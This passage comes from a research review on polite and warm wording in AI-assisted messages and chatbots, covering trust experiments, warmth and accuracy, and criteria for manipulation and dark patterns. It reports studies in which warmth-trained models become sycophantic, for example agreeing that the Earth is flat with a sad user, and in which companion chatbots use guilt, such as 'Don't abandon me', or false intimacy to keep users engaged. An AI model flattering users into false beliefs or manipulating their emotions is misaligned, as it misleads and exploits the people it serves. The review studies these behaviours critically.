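Röttger and colleagues then tested whether the altered impressions affected behaviour. In one study, 802 readers received 20p in each round and decided how much to send to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would get triple that amount and could return some of it, so sending more showed more trust. Readers sent 1.56p more, about 8% of their stake, when AI had written the paragraph. In another study, with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than paragraphs by people did.

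These gains were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more:

| | Extra money sent | Extra change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| AI changed impressions a little | 0.58p | None detected |
| AI changed impressions a lot | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

Readers may have trusted authors for giving better reasons rather than for sounding friendlier. The measure of changed impressions averaged all 20 ratings, and the biggest change was in how informative the text seemed. That explanation would fit the experiment by Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, where rewrites that changed the tone of work emails had no detectable effect on replies.

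### Advice to sound friendly or assertive

An assistant can also recommend a tone and leave the rewriting to the user. Hagedorn and Klinger tested this in two online experiments with 1,532 British adults (*AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, 2026). Participants imagined haggling with a shop over a bicycle repair and wrote one sentence about its latest offer. Software then advised them to sound either "friendly" to make a good impression or "assertive" to get a better deal.

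For some participants, the software classified the tone of the sentence and recommended a different one. For the rest, it picked the advice at random. The table shows how many people chose to change their message:

| Advice | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | 44% | 45% |
| Sound assertive | 49% | 53% |
| Matched to the message | 57% | 58% |
| Picked at random | 36% | 40% |

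People accepted the assertive advice slightly more often than the friendly advice, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Participants may have favored assertive advice because they had a tight budget and had read that they would need to be tough negotiators. The recommended tone mattered less than whether the advice responded to what they had written.

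In a third experiment, 408 people played the shop. They read original and revised messages, without knowing about the software, and rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 9:

| Revision | Statement | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier | "I would enjoy working with this customer in the future" | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| More assertive | "I would make concessions after receiving this message" | 5.2 | 4.5 |

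The assertive advice made recipients less willing to concede. Hagedorn and Klinger had expected the opposite, since earlier research found that anger can win concessions by showing that a customer won't accept a bad offer. They suggest that anger works only if recipients think strategically, and people playing a shopkeeper had no sale to lose.

The friendlier messages made a better impression, but Hagedorn and Klinger do not report how they affected concessions, so the experiment does not show whether a customer who sounds friendlier gets a better deal. Even the results for assertive messages reflect only what people said they would do.

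The revisions changed content as well as tone. One writer had been "a bit happy" with the offer but now threatened to go elsewhere. Another, advised to sound friendly, had called the shop's offers "almost unacceptable" but now said they had not met expectations. The first revision added an ultimatum and the second weakened a complaint, so recipients may have been responding to the content.

### When readers know that AI helped

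Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 US professionals to study how people react when they know that a manager used AI (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each participant read an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals and learned how much of it AI had written. Some imagined that they had sent it themselves, and others that their supervisor had.

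Over 80% of participants considered the supervisor sincere when AI had made only light edits to the email, but only about 40% did when it had written most of it. The share who accepted the supervisor as the author fell from 93% to as little as 25%. Still, participants did not rate the heavily assisted emails as less effective, and some rated them slightly higher. In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman describes this as a tension between how people see the message and how they see the sender, and warns that even medium levels of assistance carry a risk.

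Some participants called heavy use of AI "lazy" or "dishonest", and some felt that a manager who cared would have written the note personally. But a majority did not object to supervisors using AI for such an email. Participants also considered AI less suitable for praise and support than for facts and routine reminders. A bank employee therefore probably risks less by using AI to remind Sam about a document than by using it to apologise for losing Sam's savings.

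Participants judged their own use of AI more kindly than their supervisor's. Managers may do the same and underestimate how their staff will react. The survey covered only one imagined email, so it can't show whether people work less hard or answer fewer messages when they perceive less sincerity.

Recipients can react badly even to light assistance. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for messages written entirely by AI and for those it had only helped to write. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the sender handing over personal effort. This would explain why Cardon and Coman's participants tolerated a corrected draft but resented a generated one.

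In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people replied to vaccine-sceptical posts, either alone or with help from AI. Those who had help rated their replies as more effective than those who wrote alone rated theirs, but felt that the tone was less authentically their own.

The penalty and the gains in trust described earlier are compatible, because the readers who sent more money did not know that AI was involved. Hiding AI use may therefore benefit a sender in the short run, but the sender risks the penalty if the recipient finds out.

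### Does politeness still mean anything when it costs nothing?

A thoughtful message can show goodwill partly because it takes effort that people who don't care are less likely to make. If an assistant removes that effort, the message should reveal less about the sender.

Suppose half of all managers care about their teams. Writing a warm note takes ten minutes, so 80% of the caring managers write one but only 20% of the others do. A team that receives a note can be 80% confident that its manager cares. If an assistant cuts the time to ten seconds, 95% of the caring managers and 85% of the others write one. A team that receives a note can then be only 53% confident, barely above the 50% it would start with before seeing any note.

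In this example, sending a polite note now earns a manager little credit, but not sending one still counts against them. Among managers who sent nothing, 20% cared about their teams before the assistant was introduced, and 25% did afterwards.

The study of political paragraphs found signs of this levelling. On 22 of the 29 characteristics that readers judged, their impressions of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than their impressions of paragraphs people wrote themselves. AI also changed impressions most for writers whose own paragraphs had made the worst impression. Some paragraphs get low ratings by chance, and almost any replacement would score higher. This probably explains part of the second pattern, but it doesn't explain the reduced variation.

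Röttger and colleagues suggest that text may become a poorer guide to a writer's character and competence, and that employers may already distrust written applications. But readers in their June 2026 trust game still rewarded AI-written paragraphs, so people had evidently not learned to discount polished writing, at least when nobody mentioned AI.

Politeness may also keep some of its value. Typing "please" never took much effort, so effort can't be the only reason people appreciate it. Polite phrases can also be useful to the reader, whether a person or a program chose them. "If you have time" helps Sam if the bank does accept a late document. Thanking a colleague for staying late on Tuesday shows that the sender noticed.

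Generic warmth loses the most value when an assistant can write it, because it mattered mainly as evidence that the sender had made an effort. One person whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed disliked canned replies because they suggested that the sender had not taken the time to add a personal note. Senders can still show goodwill through details that a generic draft would lack, or through something that takes effort, such as a phone call. The details may not remain a reliable sign of goodwill for long, because an assistant that can read the sender's old emails and calendar could supply them too.

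## Does a polite or warm tone make people follow advice, even when it is wrong?

A chatbot's tone could affect whether users follow its advice, which matters most when the advice is wrong. Friendliness does harm if a cheerful "Great question!" makes Sam less likely to check the bank chatbot's false claim that a phone bill counts as proof of address.

In recent experiments, people found advice more persuasive, and less manipulative, when it was phrased as a polite suggestion rather than an order. Adding praise and emojis to an already civil answer had small and inconsistent effects. Separately, training a model to be warm can make its answers less accurate.

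### Blunt, polite and "leaky" corrections

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested how a chatbot should correct someone who is about to ignore good advice. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine, for example, having high blood pressure but planning a fast-food dinner. Each person told a chatbot about the plan, received a one- or two-sentence correction and rated it. Everyone did this twice, once with a personal decision about diet, sleep or spending, and once with a decision that affects society, such as whether to fly, save water or vote.

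GPT-4o wrote the corrections, and each participant saw only one of three styles:

- Direct corrections gave an order, such as "You should save your money instead."
- Polite corrections made a suggestion, such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- "Verbal leakage" imitated a slip of the tongue. The chatbot started to criticise the plan, hesitated and then rephrased, as in "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to consider".

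The table shows the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, and how often participants wrote that they would change their plan:

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Attention and thought | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
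| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Polite corrections made people less angry than direct ones, seemed less of a threat to their freedom and were more persuasive, as reactance theory would predict. Some people who received orders wanted to defy them. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew the advice to go to bed was right.

The threat scale includes items about pressure, freedom to choose, and whether the message "tried to manipulate me". Polite wording therefore persuaded people more while seeming less manipulative. Yet GPT-4o had the same instruction in all three styles to move the user towards a particular behaviour.

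Participants may have judged this correctly, since a suggestion leaves more room to refuse than an order. But a chatbot that skilfully steered people towards a bad choice might get the same low score, so asking users whether they feel manipulated is a poor way to detect manipulation. Cox and colleagues also report only the combined score, which doesn't show how much the answers about manipulation fell on their own.

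Participants found the polite chatbot dull, calling it "bland" and "generic", and one said they "would probably just forget about it". Verbal leakage amused some people and offended others. In these short exchanges, the polite chatbot still got people to pay attention and think about as well as the other two styles did. Dullness might matter more in a chatbot that coaches someone every day for months.

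The experiment did not isolate tone completely. The researchers told GPT-4o that direct corrections did not need reasons, but did not say this about polite ones. One polite message recommended public transport or cycling to reduce the user's carbon footprint, and participants might find it more persuasive because it gives a reason. Cox and colleagues reply that participants' comments focused on style, but people don't always know what persuaded them.

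The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even if the second set added no information, the polite and direct averages would still be more than three standard errors apart on anger, threat and persuasiveness, but the gap in persuasiveness between verbal leakage and direct orders would no longer be statistically significant.

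Even the polite corrections scored below the midpoint of 4 for persuasiveness, and two thirds of the responses to them did not commit to a change. Participants also did not have to give up a real dinner. Cox and colleagues cite a study of exercise robots by Rea and colleagues, in which people exercised harder with an impolite robot than with a polite one, which they considered friendly but sometimes insincere.

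An experiment by Carpenter and Pascual compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse. People found requests with the reminder less threatening than the other two kinds and were more likely to comply with them. If the same is true of chatbots, telling people they can refuse may matter more than polite wording.

The chatbot was right in every scenario, because the participant had supposedly resolved to eat better or save money and was about to break that resolution. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would follow polite advice that was wrong, although the phrase "have you considered" would soften bad advice just as easily.

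### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied the chatbot's tone and whether its answers were correct. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

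Each of the six questions appeared with the chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right, and the researchers randomly varied which three. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or warm chatbot. They created the warm answers by having a model rewrite the neutral ones in a friendly style with emojis, so both chatbots gave essentially the same information at first. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

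The analysis used logistic regression, in which a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds. To turn a coefficient into an odds ratio, one raises the number e (about 2.718) to that power. For agreement with wrong answers, the coefficient was 0.72, so warmth multiplied the odds by e^0.72, or 2.05. The ranges in the table are 95% margins of error worked out from the published standard errors:

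| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds ratio | Range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.72 | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | +0.66 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | +0.47 | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | 0.077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | 0.347 |
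| Answered correctly, all questions | +0.18 | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 | 0.225 |

If someone would accept the neutral chatbot's wrong answers 40% of the time, the odds are two to three. Multiplying those odds by 2.05 raises the rate to 58%. That would be a large effect, but the margin of error runs from 42% to 72%.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong. One estimate fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other just outside, but that small difference doesn't support their conclusion that warmth increases agreement specifically when the chatbot is wrong.

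If warmth has an effect, it may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. That would help users of an accurate chatbot and harm users of an inaccurate one. This chatbot was right half the time, so the gains and losses would largely cancel out, which fits the lack of a significant effect on overall accuracy.

People could agree more with wrong answers without getting significantly fewer questions right because each question had three wrong options. Some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The estimated effect on accuracy is also negative, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial loss.

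The finding about wrong answers could also be a fluke. Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warmth on eight outcomes: the five in the table, and whether people asked the chatbot anything, consulted another AI source or visited an ordinary website. Only the finding about wrong answers was significant. If warmth had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The tests overlap, which lowers that chance, but a single result of 0.030 is still weak evidence. The researchers' original hypothesis was about agreement in general, where the p-value was 0.077.

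The study's selection of participants may have hidden part of a real effect. The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they seemed not to be trying. But someone who completely trusted a warm chatbot might do the same. Most people also dropped out on learning they had to install a browser extension, and those who stayed may be more comfortable with technology than most.

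Warmth did not detectably change how much people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking seemed to depend on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's warmth may influence which answer people choose when sources conflict, such as when the chatbot gives "elephants" and a website gives "dolphins". The researchers call this influence subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions. But each participant used only one of the two chatbots and had no colder version to compare it with. Four of the seven saw the warmth as a negative, including one who found the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

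In an earlier trivia game, the effect was much smaller. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, showed 50 people the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I believe it's", but not the answer itself. Participants could either rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised the agent's perceived warmth by 33% on average, but reliance by only 1.7%.

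In that game, perceived competence predicted people's reliance on the agent better than perceived warmth did. Greetings also raised perceived competence by 8%. When a friendly opening increases reliance, it may therefore do so by making the system seem more capable rather than more likeable.

### An assistant that persuaded less when it was warm

A second experiment by the same team gave almost the opposite result. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the recommended budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

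Participants then questioned an assistant that used GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and gave it the same arguments for every participant. Afterwards, participants made the decision and rated their confidence again.

The assistant was either neutral or warm, with the warm version adding praise such as "Great question" and emojis. It also gave either general explanations or tailored ones, which used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A larger fall in confidence in the experts means that the assistant was more persuasive:

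| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The percentages cover only people who had approved the budget at first.

When the explanations were general, the warm assistant was about 7 points less persuasive than the neutral one (p = 0.031). When they were tailored, it was about 4 points more persuasive, though chance could easily explain that difference. Across both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced persuasion by an average of 1.9 points, but the margin of error runs from a 6.5-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase, so the results don't show that warm assistants are less persuasive in general.

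The 7-point estimate may also be too high. The researchers calculated the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting, which works out at about 9.5 points. When a study finds a significant effect smaller than that, the estimate tends to be too high, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

Warm answers were also slightly easier to read than neutral ones. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for readability, the effect of warmth on its own was no longer significant. But making the answers warmer had changed their readability, so the adjustment can't show whether warmth or readability mattered.

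Tone had little apparent effect on decisions. Some people who had first approved the budget talked to a neutral assistant and others to a warm one, and 57% in both groups switched to rejecting it. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 11 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect remains possible.

The assistant seems to have had far more influence than its tone. More than half of those who agreed with the experts changed sides, while only 9.5% of those who disagreed with the experts moved towards them. Everyone talked to an assistant, so we can't know how many would have changed their minds just by thinking again. But thinking again would probably not have shifted opinion so heavily in one direction.

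This experiment measured whether people follow an AI system rather than experts. It did not test whether people follow wrong advice, because the AI and the experts both gave opinions about an imaginary project for which the researchers had defined no correct answer.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the experiments compared politeness or warmth with different things. Cox and colleagues compared polite suggestions with blunt orders. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, the neutral version was already friendly:

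| | Perceived warmth, neutral version | Perceived warmth, warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 4.78 | 5.66 |
| Flood budget | 4.49 | 5.41 |

Participants placed even the neutral chatbots on the warm side of the 7-point scale, and rated the warmer ones less than one point higher. A bank makes a bigger change by replacing "You must upload this" with a suggestion than by adding a smiling emoji to a courteous answer.

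The wording also mixed two kinds of politeness. Phrases such as "have you considered" are mostly negative politeness, while praise and emojis are positive politeness. Reactance gives no reason to expect positive politeness to work. Praise also presumes a closeness that users may not feel towards an assistant that gives advice on flood defences.

That helps explain why Cox and colleagues found clearer benefits. It doesn't explain why warmth increased agreement with wrong trivia answers but made the flood assistant less persuasive, since both warm chatbots used praise and emojis.

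Formality might explain this. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which emoticons in formal settings made the writer seem less competent but no warmer. An emoji may seem frivolous beside a public budget even if it seems harmless beside a fact about elephants. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because participants found the assistant with emojis warmer and trusted its competence only slightly less, a difference that was not significant.

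Uncertainty and stakes are another possible explanation. People answering trivia questions often had conflicting sources and had to choose one answer, while those judging the flood budget had no facts to check and nothing to lose. Yazan and colleagues think uncertainty may therefore have mattered less for the flood budget. But the stakes were low in both tasks, since participants earned only 10p per trivia question.

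Chance explains the conflict at least as well as any of these. The two main findings point in opposite directions, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.031, and each comes from one part of a study in which the overall effect of warmth was not significant. If adding warmth to a civil answer has almost no effect, two experiments that each test several outcomes could easily produce two such findings.

### When training for warmth changes the answer

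Yazan and colleagues changed only the tone and kept the initial answers or arguments the same. But training a model to be friendlier may also change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen.

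They compared each warm model with its original on questions that have correct answers. On average, the share of wrong answers rose on all four tests:

| Test | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Across all the tests, warm models were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer incorrectly. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions.

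The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model. In one example, a user who was feeling down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

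When users stated a false belief, warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap was still about 7 points when users expressed no belief, so a general loss of accuracy accounts for about 7 of the 11 points and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, for roughly 4.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better, so extra training alone was probably not the cause. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. This suggests that the training had not simply made them less capable, and that those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

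The definition of warmth may account for part of the result, because it included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also learn to validate their beliefs. That would help explain the sycophancy, but not the extra errors on trivia questions where the user had expressed no feeling or belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the five models date from 2024 and that companies may now use training methods that avoid the problem. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Their experiment supports the claim that these models became less accurate when the researchers made them warmer in this way. The headline of the University of Oxford's announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), is broader than that finding because it covers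 friendly chatbots in general.

How a company adds warmth to its messages may matter more than how much it adds. If a bank's staff write a correct answer about proof of address and put "Great question!" in front of it, the answer stays correct. Instructing a model to be warm is riskier, even without further training. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models and found that they lost accuracy, though the losses were smaller and less consistent than those from training models to be warm.

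A less accurate chatbot misleads more people even if its tone has no effect on them. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and users accept 40% of its wrong answers. Then 8 in 100 answers mislead someone. If training for warmth raises the error rate by 7.4 points, that number rises to 11. If warmth also doubles the odds that users accept a wrong answer, as in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, it rises to about 16. The evidence that training for warmth increases errors is much stronger than the evidence that warmth makes users more likely to accept them.

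Users may not notice that anything is wrong, because they tend to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side became about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more.

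In a separate experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues used written disputes in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. They varied whether the reply took the user's side and whether it sounded human or machine-like. Taking the user's side had similar effects in both styles, so a reply doesn't need a friendly tone to mislead someone. A company therefore can't rely on customer ratings to choose between a warm chatbot and a neutral one. If the warm one agrees with customers more often, they may prefer it even when its advice is worse.

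## When does friendly wording count as manipulation?

The experiment by Cox and colleagues showed that recipients' impressions are a poor test of manipulation. Researchers and lawmakers use several other tests, which give the same result for outright lies but different results for many friendly messages.

### Five criteria

Influence might count as manipulation because it:

- bypasses reflection, by producing a reaction before people consider their reasons
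- deceives people
- exploits an emotion, such as guilt or loneliness
- serves the sender against the recipient's interests
- would fail if the sender explained the tactic

Some definitions of manipulation are too broad if applied literally. Readers rarely stop to think about "please", so ordinary courtesy would be manipulative if every automatic reaction counted. A better test is whether the wording makes the decision harder to think about. Similarly, a clinic may frighten patients by writing that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke, but fear is a reasonable response to that fact. A message exploits fear if it provokes more fear than the facts justify or uses fear to rush people into deciding.

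Conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A parent who makes a teenager feel guilty for not studying may serve the teenager's interests and still be manipulative. A landlord who openly asks for more rent acts against the tenant's interests but doesn't manipulate the tenant.

The disclosure test works well for Sam's reminder. If the bank explained that it writes "could you" because customers dislike orders, Sam would probably still upload the document. But some tactics work on people who know about them. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* describes a list of 37 such patterns from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. The center's researchers argue that a chatbot can shape attachment and decisions even when users understand that they are talking to a machine, because people still feel rapport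 and want to return favours. Labelling such a chatbot as an AI would not make it harmless.

### Nudges and dark patterns

Designers distinguish between nudges, which usually aim to help the user, and dark patterns, which exploit the user. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing the costs. A dark pattern steers users towards what the provider wants by misleading them, pressuring them or playing on their emotions.

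Alberts and colleagues explain why nudges are hard to separate from manipulation. Motives are often mixed, as when a reminder helps someone open a bank account and also gains the bank a customer. People disagree about what is in someone's best interest. A well-meant nudge can also do harm, for example by shaming someone about what they eat. Designers have also come to use the word "nudge" for tactics that use fear, deception or social pressure for a supposedly good end.

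Suppose a language-learning app sends a plain reminder to 1,000 users who have stopped practising, and 40 come back. It sends "I miss you" to another 1,000, and 60 come back. The second message looks like a nudge if most of the 20 extra users are later glad they returned, but like a dark pattern if most regret the time they spent. Its wording and its effect on use are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to classify it.

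Alberts and colleagues define dark patterns regardless of intention, so applying the definition doesn't require guessing at motives. In their definition, a dark pattern steers behaviour by arousing emotions such as guilt or by giving users a false picture of the system or their own actions, and it involves methods or goals that users don't know about or haven't agreed to. Someone who deliberately chooses a strict habit-tracking app has agreed to some pressure. A mental health app that frightens its users by default may be a dark pattern even if its makers mean well.

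### Manipulative tactics and friendly misfires

Alberts and colleagues conducted their study in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, and focused mostly on phone notifications. The 11 participants turned on nearly all their notifications for about a week and recorded the ones whose wording bothered them, producing 125 diary entries. They also took part in interviews and group workshops.

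The researchers separated manipulative tactics from wording that was meant to please or help but misfired:

| Type of wording | Example | Survey respondents | Diary entries | Interviewees, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative: playing on emotions | An app that claims it will miss a departing user | 21% | 10% | 5 |
| Manipulative: pushiness | A self-checkout that keeps ordering a shopper to clear the bagging area | 26% | 20% | 1 |
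| Manipulative: mothering | A phone that tells its owner to wind down for bed | 8% | 5% | 6 |
| Manipulative: passive aggression | "Duo says you're ignoring him", from the language app Duolingo | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Misfire: tactlessness | An offer of alcohol to someone who used to drink too much | 50% | 30% | 10 |
| Misfire: unsuitable tone | An investment app that writes "good job" | 35% | 22% | 8 |
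| Misfire: obviously faked care or understanding | A scripted question about whether the user is having a good day | 39% | 15% | 5 |

More survey respondents described each kind of misfire than any manipulative tactic. One misfire spoiled a proud moment but didn't manipulate the recipient. They had just climbed a mountain for the first time when an app announced that they had reached 73% of their step goal.

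The researchers surveyed people about what had annoyed them, then decided which examples were manipulative. Some of these decisions are debatable. Whether a scripted question about someone's day plays on emotions depends on whether the designer wanted to keep people in the app or was trying, unsuccessfully, to be pleasant. Counting pushiness as manipulation is also questionable. A self-checkout that orders shoppers to clear the bagging area may be irritating, but it hides nothing and helps them finish, so it meets few of the criteria for manipulation.

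Mothering is harder to classify because it may serve the user's interests. One interviewee thought designers should let people make their own decisions and shouldn't assume too much about their well-being. This is an objection to paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good, so it applies even when the advice is sound.

Participants objected much less to simple courtesy. One said that basic pleasantries such as "please" were fine, but that an app trying to be a friend was "cringy". Others felt that a company had to earn the right to use familiar language, as Brown and Levinson's theory would predict.

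### When the friendliness becomes a relationship

People may talk to a companion chatbot every day for months, whereas a notification gets a few seconds of attention. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier work to this sustained use. It defines these patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to form and look after relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own.

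The researchers drew on interviews and diaries from people who considered themselves in a romantic relationship with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and their own test conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. They identified seven patterns:

- starting arguments that draw the user back in
- isolating the user from other people
- creating a false sense of intimacy
- endlessly coaxing the user to continue
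- asking the user for care
- validating the user too much
- making the user doubt their own thoughts

Endless coaxing to keep chatting can look like politeness. Hiniker and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots often praised the request, answered it and then offered to do more. The warm trivia chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues followed the same formula. Whether this is a dark pattern depends on whose interests it serves. Further offers may help someone planning a week of dinners find another recipe, but they may also waste ten minutes for someone who wanted one fact.

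A plea for care can make users feel guilty when they have a relationship with a chatbot, whereas the same plea from a bank would just seem strange. One person's companion chatbot would suddenly write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. The user could make it generate a different reply, but felt bad about doing so because it seemed like ignoring what "she" had said.

The position paper doesn't estimate how common the patterns are, and its evidence about motives varies. Some users reported that arguments used up their free messages and they had to pay to continue, which links the pattern directly to revenue. In other cases, the researchers only suggest how a company could make money from a pattern. A chatbot may have learned to flatter because people rated flattering answers highly, even if the company had no plan to use flattery to sell subscriptions.

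### Three messages compared

The table applies the five criteria to Sam's polite reminder, a message that a new driver received in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the kind of notification that Alberts and colleagues discuss:

| | "If you have time, could you upload your proof of address by Friday?" | "You're so close to hitting the road and making some money while driving" | "I miss you" |
|---|---|---|---|
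| Bypasses reflection? | No | Perhaps, if excitement crowds out doubts | Partly, because people may respond to it socially |
| Deceives? | Only if Friday is a strict deadline | Only if the driver isn't close or won't make money | False, but few people believe it |
| Exploits emotion? | No | Hope, mildly | Guilt or affection |
| Serves the sender against the recipient? | No, if Sam wants the account | Depends on whether driving pays | Yes, if the user is better off without the app |
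| Would fail if explained? | No | Probably not | For many people, but not all |

The reminder's main risk is in its content. If the bank will cancel the application on Friday, "If you have time" hides a serious consequence, and the blunt version would serve Sam better. "Sorry to bother you" is also untrue, since software feels no regret, but Sam's decision doesn't depend on it.

The main problem with the "I miss you" notification, by contrast, is its use of guilt rather than its literal falsehood. Participants in the study by Alberts and colleagues called such feelings "false" or a "lie", but they all knew that a person had scripted the messages. One still felt sad about ignoring an app while wanting to be free to ignore it. There is good reason to call the message manipulative, even if it usually fails, because it uses guilt to work against a choice the user has already made.

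The driver message is the hardest of the three to judge. Wang and colleagues write that drivers and the company share a goal, "getting drivers on the road". There is a reasonable case for this, since the drivers had created accounts themselves and could earn nothing until they finished the paperwork. A cheerful message that only one step remains is useful to a driver as well as encouraging.

But the company can gain from trips that leave the driver worse off. Suppose the company takes $6 an hour, leaving the driver $18, and the driver spends $7 of that on fuel and wear. The driver then earns $11 an hour. That is a good deal if the driver's next best job pays $9 and a bad one if it pays $15, but the company makes $6 an hour in either case.

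The study can't show which kind of driver was more common, because it recorded replies and first trips but not earnings or regrets. The message in the table first asked whether the driver was still interested, so it may have gone to people who had stopped halfway. Some may have been stuck on a form, while others may have found out what insurance would cost. "You're so close" encourages both groups to finish, although nearly finishing the paperwork isn't evidence that driving will pay.

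The shared goal is therefore a fair defence of cheerful messages to drivers who want to start, but a weak one when drivers have doubts. The tone would be easier to defend if the messages also gave typical earnings after costs, because drivers could then take encouragement from them and still make an informed choice.

Who writes the message matters too. Another message in the study introduced its sender by name as the driver's "Account Specialist". If a program wrote and sent that message, the driver could wrongly believe a person had taken an interest in them. Wang and colleagues proposed using their program to suggest replies for support staff to use, which would at least keep a person involved.

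### Bluntness also influences people

A company could reply that it has to write in some tone, and that every tone influences people. The experiment by Cox and colleagues supports this, since orders made some people want to do the opposite. If the bank removes "could you" from Sam's reminder, the new wording will still influence Sam. A curt message might even frighten Sam into acting faster than a polite one would.

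In the study by Alberts and colleagues, 61% of survey respondents favoured neutral, direct language. They meant something between stiff and overexcited, which is still a choice of tone.

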